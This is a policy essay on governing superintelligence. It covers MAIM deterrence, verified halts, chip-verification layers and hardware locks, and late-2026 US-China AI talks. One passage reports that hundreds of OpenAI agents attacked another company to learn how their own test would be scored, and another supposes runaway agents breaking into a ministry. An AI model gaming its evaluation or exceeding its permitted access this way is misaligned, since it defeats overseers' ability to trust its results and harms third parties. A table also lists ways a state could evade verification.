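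Defence analysts worry most about escalation. Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper appeared. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so a state that does not attack is safe. Under MAIM, they threaten a preventive attack on a country that has not used force. That country's government may not accept that the attacker meant only to stop a training run, especially if the attack hits a power plant that also supplies a city.

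As precautions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, build large data centres away from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". They argue that deterrence is better than the alternatives, which does not require showing that it is safe.

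Sabotage has two further weaknesses. First, it mostly just delays a rival. A company whose three-month training run fails has lost three months but can start again, so the saboteur has to succeed repeatedly while the rival improves its defences. Second, sabotage can do little about a finished model, because the saboteur would have to find every copy.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. The public record does not support this. American companies were still releasing new flagship models in November 2026, and China is not known to have threatened any of them. Covert sabotage would leave little trace, so a lack of news reports doesn't show that none has happened. But a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, and neither government has publicly said what it would attack. Perhaps neither yet believes that anyone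 is close to a decisive advantage.

MAIM would also make an agreement harder to reach if governments relied on it alone. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its chips and spread them across many sites, where inspectors would struggle to find them. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept verification rather than to sustain a standoff for decades, so the strategy ends up depending on the same inspections as a treaty.

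### A halt that both sides can check

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. This objection is strong against an unverified promise to stop, but much weaker against the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who also assume that states distrust each other and devote much of their text to verification.

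Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit compute, monitor data centres and ban research that makes cheating harder to detect. If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", ranging from sanctions to sabotage and force. The draft keeps MAIM's threat of attack but ties it to a written limit, so a government would know in advance what might provoke one.

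If a verified halt worked, states would no longer have to choose between building a system they might not control and watching a rival build one. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically good enough if states adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

Whether states could check such an agreement depends partly on engineering. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification, three that rely on devices and three on people. The last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

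| Layer | What it can reveal | What exists today | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Chips that can prove which firmware they run; early location checks | Use older chips or tamper with new ones |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether many chips are training one model together | Ordinary network monitors, but none that a hostile state would trust | Disguise the traffic |
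| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the activity matches what the owner declared | Research | Imitate a permitted activity |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Legal protection in some countries | Frighten or carefully select staff |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps in the official account | A method from arms control | Coach the staff |
| Spying and satellites | Undeclared sites | Widespread use by major powers | Build small or hide underground |

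Several imperfect layers of verification can add up to a good system. If each of the six layers has an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. But three of the layers are devices that work only on chips that inspectors know about. If a state trains a model on hidden chips, only the other three layers can catch it, and the chance falls to about 78%. An inventory of chips therefore matters as much as good sensors.

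The human layers of verification are ready first, but they work better in the United States than in China. An engineer in California can take a secret to a journalist or a court, but one in China would risk a long prison sentence for doing so. In the Soviet Union, the germ-weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected. The American government would therefore probably want stronger technical checks, while China might complain that whistleblowers expose only the American side.

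In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious device, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), that would enforce the rules as well as report on them. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a secure processor that monitors the chip's instructions. The processor would block any instruction that broke the agreed rules, for example by taking a training run over the limit. If somebody opened the case, the device would disable the chip. States could later change the rules through a software update that no country could issue alone.

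This would ease much of the worry about secrecy, because the processor could confirm that a run was within the limits without revealing the model. So far it is only a design, and no AI chip on sale is known to contain such a device. It would have to withstand attack by governments that have the chip in their own laboratories for years. Suspicion of the manufacturer is another obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in a chip it sold in China, which the company denied. Petrie and colleagues want designs that every party can examine, but a country would still have to verify that the chips it receives match the published design.

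Replacing the world's chips would also take time. If the stock doubles each year and every new chip contains the device from a certain date, half of all chips will have it one year later and seven-eighths three years later. Owners would have to move the remaining old chips into monitored data centres or destroy them.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a different solution to the problem of secrecy. An AI system could inspect a laboratory's code and instructions and report only whether it was complying. Unlike a human inspector, who might learn trade secrets, the system could be erased afterwards. They call the idea speculative. It also needs an AI that both governments trust to judge honestly, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company to find out how their own test would be scored.

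An agreement would also create dangers. Secret development would become more tempting, because anyone who cheated would have no competitors once everyone else had stopped. An organisation that could inspect every large data centre, or switch off chips anywhere, would hold a great deal of power, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse. If chips keep getting cheaper during a halt, developers could make several years of progress in a few months once the limits are lifted.

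Defenders can reply that verification need not be perfect if the states face a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the conditions for verification are favourable, because it worked best in the past for weapons that inspectors could tell apart from civilian goods and that the economy did not rely on. AI in 2026 fits that description badly, and inspectors would have to examine many innocent users of the same chips.

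### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026, though not publicly about halting it. The first of these talks took place in September as part of a regular round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue in that series of negotiations. Officials of the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement.

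When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. In both, the governments plan to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but the wording differs. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026". A day later, China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026".

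CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text still uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The difference mostly reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but it could still cause trouble in a treaty, because the White House would understand a ban on "super intelligence" differently from the researchers who proposed it.

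China also gives the dialogue a smaller role than the United Nations. When a reporter asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

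In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. This matters for deterrence because, if an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would need to find out quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack.

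Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the Chinese account, reported in the Rediff article, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader statement with no specific commitments.

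VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit contains the military agreement. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement would cover much more, but only if someone defined what counts as a major military action and found a way to check the software inside a weapon. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

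The two governments confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November, according to an article in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Whether it took place remains unconfirmed. On 24 November, Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it still lacks basic details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In the Medicare breach, for example, such a channel would not have helped until OpenAI told Australia.

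Chips remain the main dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new American chip restrictions could strain relations further. The restrictions also complicate verification, because a halt would require both countries to track chips closely, and Chinese officials have seen the United States use its knowledge of the chip trade to hold their industry back.

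Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, too, a state that is behind has to fear uncontrolled AI much more before it joins a pause. Talks may still be worthwhile, since McGuire also thinks they could help both governments understand the risks. American and Soviet diplomats also began with a hotline, in 1963, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles nine years later.

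### What one state can do now, and what it costs

A government that thinks a halt may be necessary can prepare for it without waiting for its rivals. Most of the preparations slow its own developers very little. The table lists the main ones, with rough judgements of their downsides.

| Step | What it would make possible later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register AI chips and large data centres | Inspectors have a list to check against | Paperwork, and a target list for saboteurs if it leaks |
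| Require location checks on new chips | Officials notice smuggling sooner | Some foreign buyers turn to other suppliers |
| Pay for research on verification | Devices are ready when negotiators need them | Perhaps $200 million a year |
| Make companies report serious incidents | The hotline has something to transmit | Embarrassment and legal risk for companies |
| Protect staff who report violations | Secret training becomes harder | Some leaks of trade secrets and some false reports |
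| Protect weights against foreign states | Fewer stolen copies survive a halt | Slower research and higher spending |
| Pass a law that allows a halt | A court is less likely to overturn the order | Officials could misuse it against companies they dislike |

Research on verification probably offers the best value for money. The hypothetical budget of $200 million equals 0.04% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026, and the results would also help a government that only wants to catch chip smugglers. The research has to begin early, because a device that reaches the market in 2029 won't cover chips sold before then.

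The law carries the greatest political risk. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 showed how easily a government can use a vague power against a company it is quarrelling with. Congress could reduce the danger by specifying the conditions under which the government can order a halt, requiring an independent body to confirm that they have been met, and letting the order lapse after 90 days unless Congress renews it. Each safeguard would also slow the government's response in an emergency.

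Better security for model weights keeps a rival from copying a model, but it also keeps the rival from seeing what the laboratory is doing, which may make the rival more afraid. A government can offset this by publishing how much computing power its developers use and by letting outside experts describe the results of safety tests.

Governments should also practise stopping large training runs. An agency could ask each frontier developer to halt all of its runs for a day and prove to inspectors that it had done so. A company with 100,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour would lose computing time worth about $4.8 million. Officials would learn how long a stop takes and which runs they had not known about.

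Some steps make sense only if the rival responds. A country that opened its newest data centres to foreign inspectors on its own would reveal secrets and get nothing in return. It could instead offer a trial at one older data centre, where inspectors from both countries test their equipment on a model that is already public. The host would reveal very little, and if the rival refused, it would lose only some diplomatic effort. If the rival accepted, engineers from both countries would learn which of the proposed devices work.
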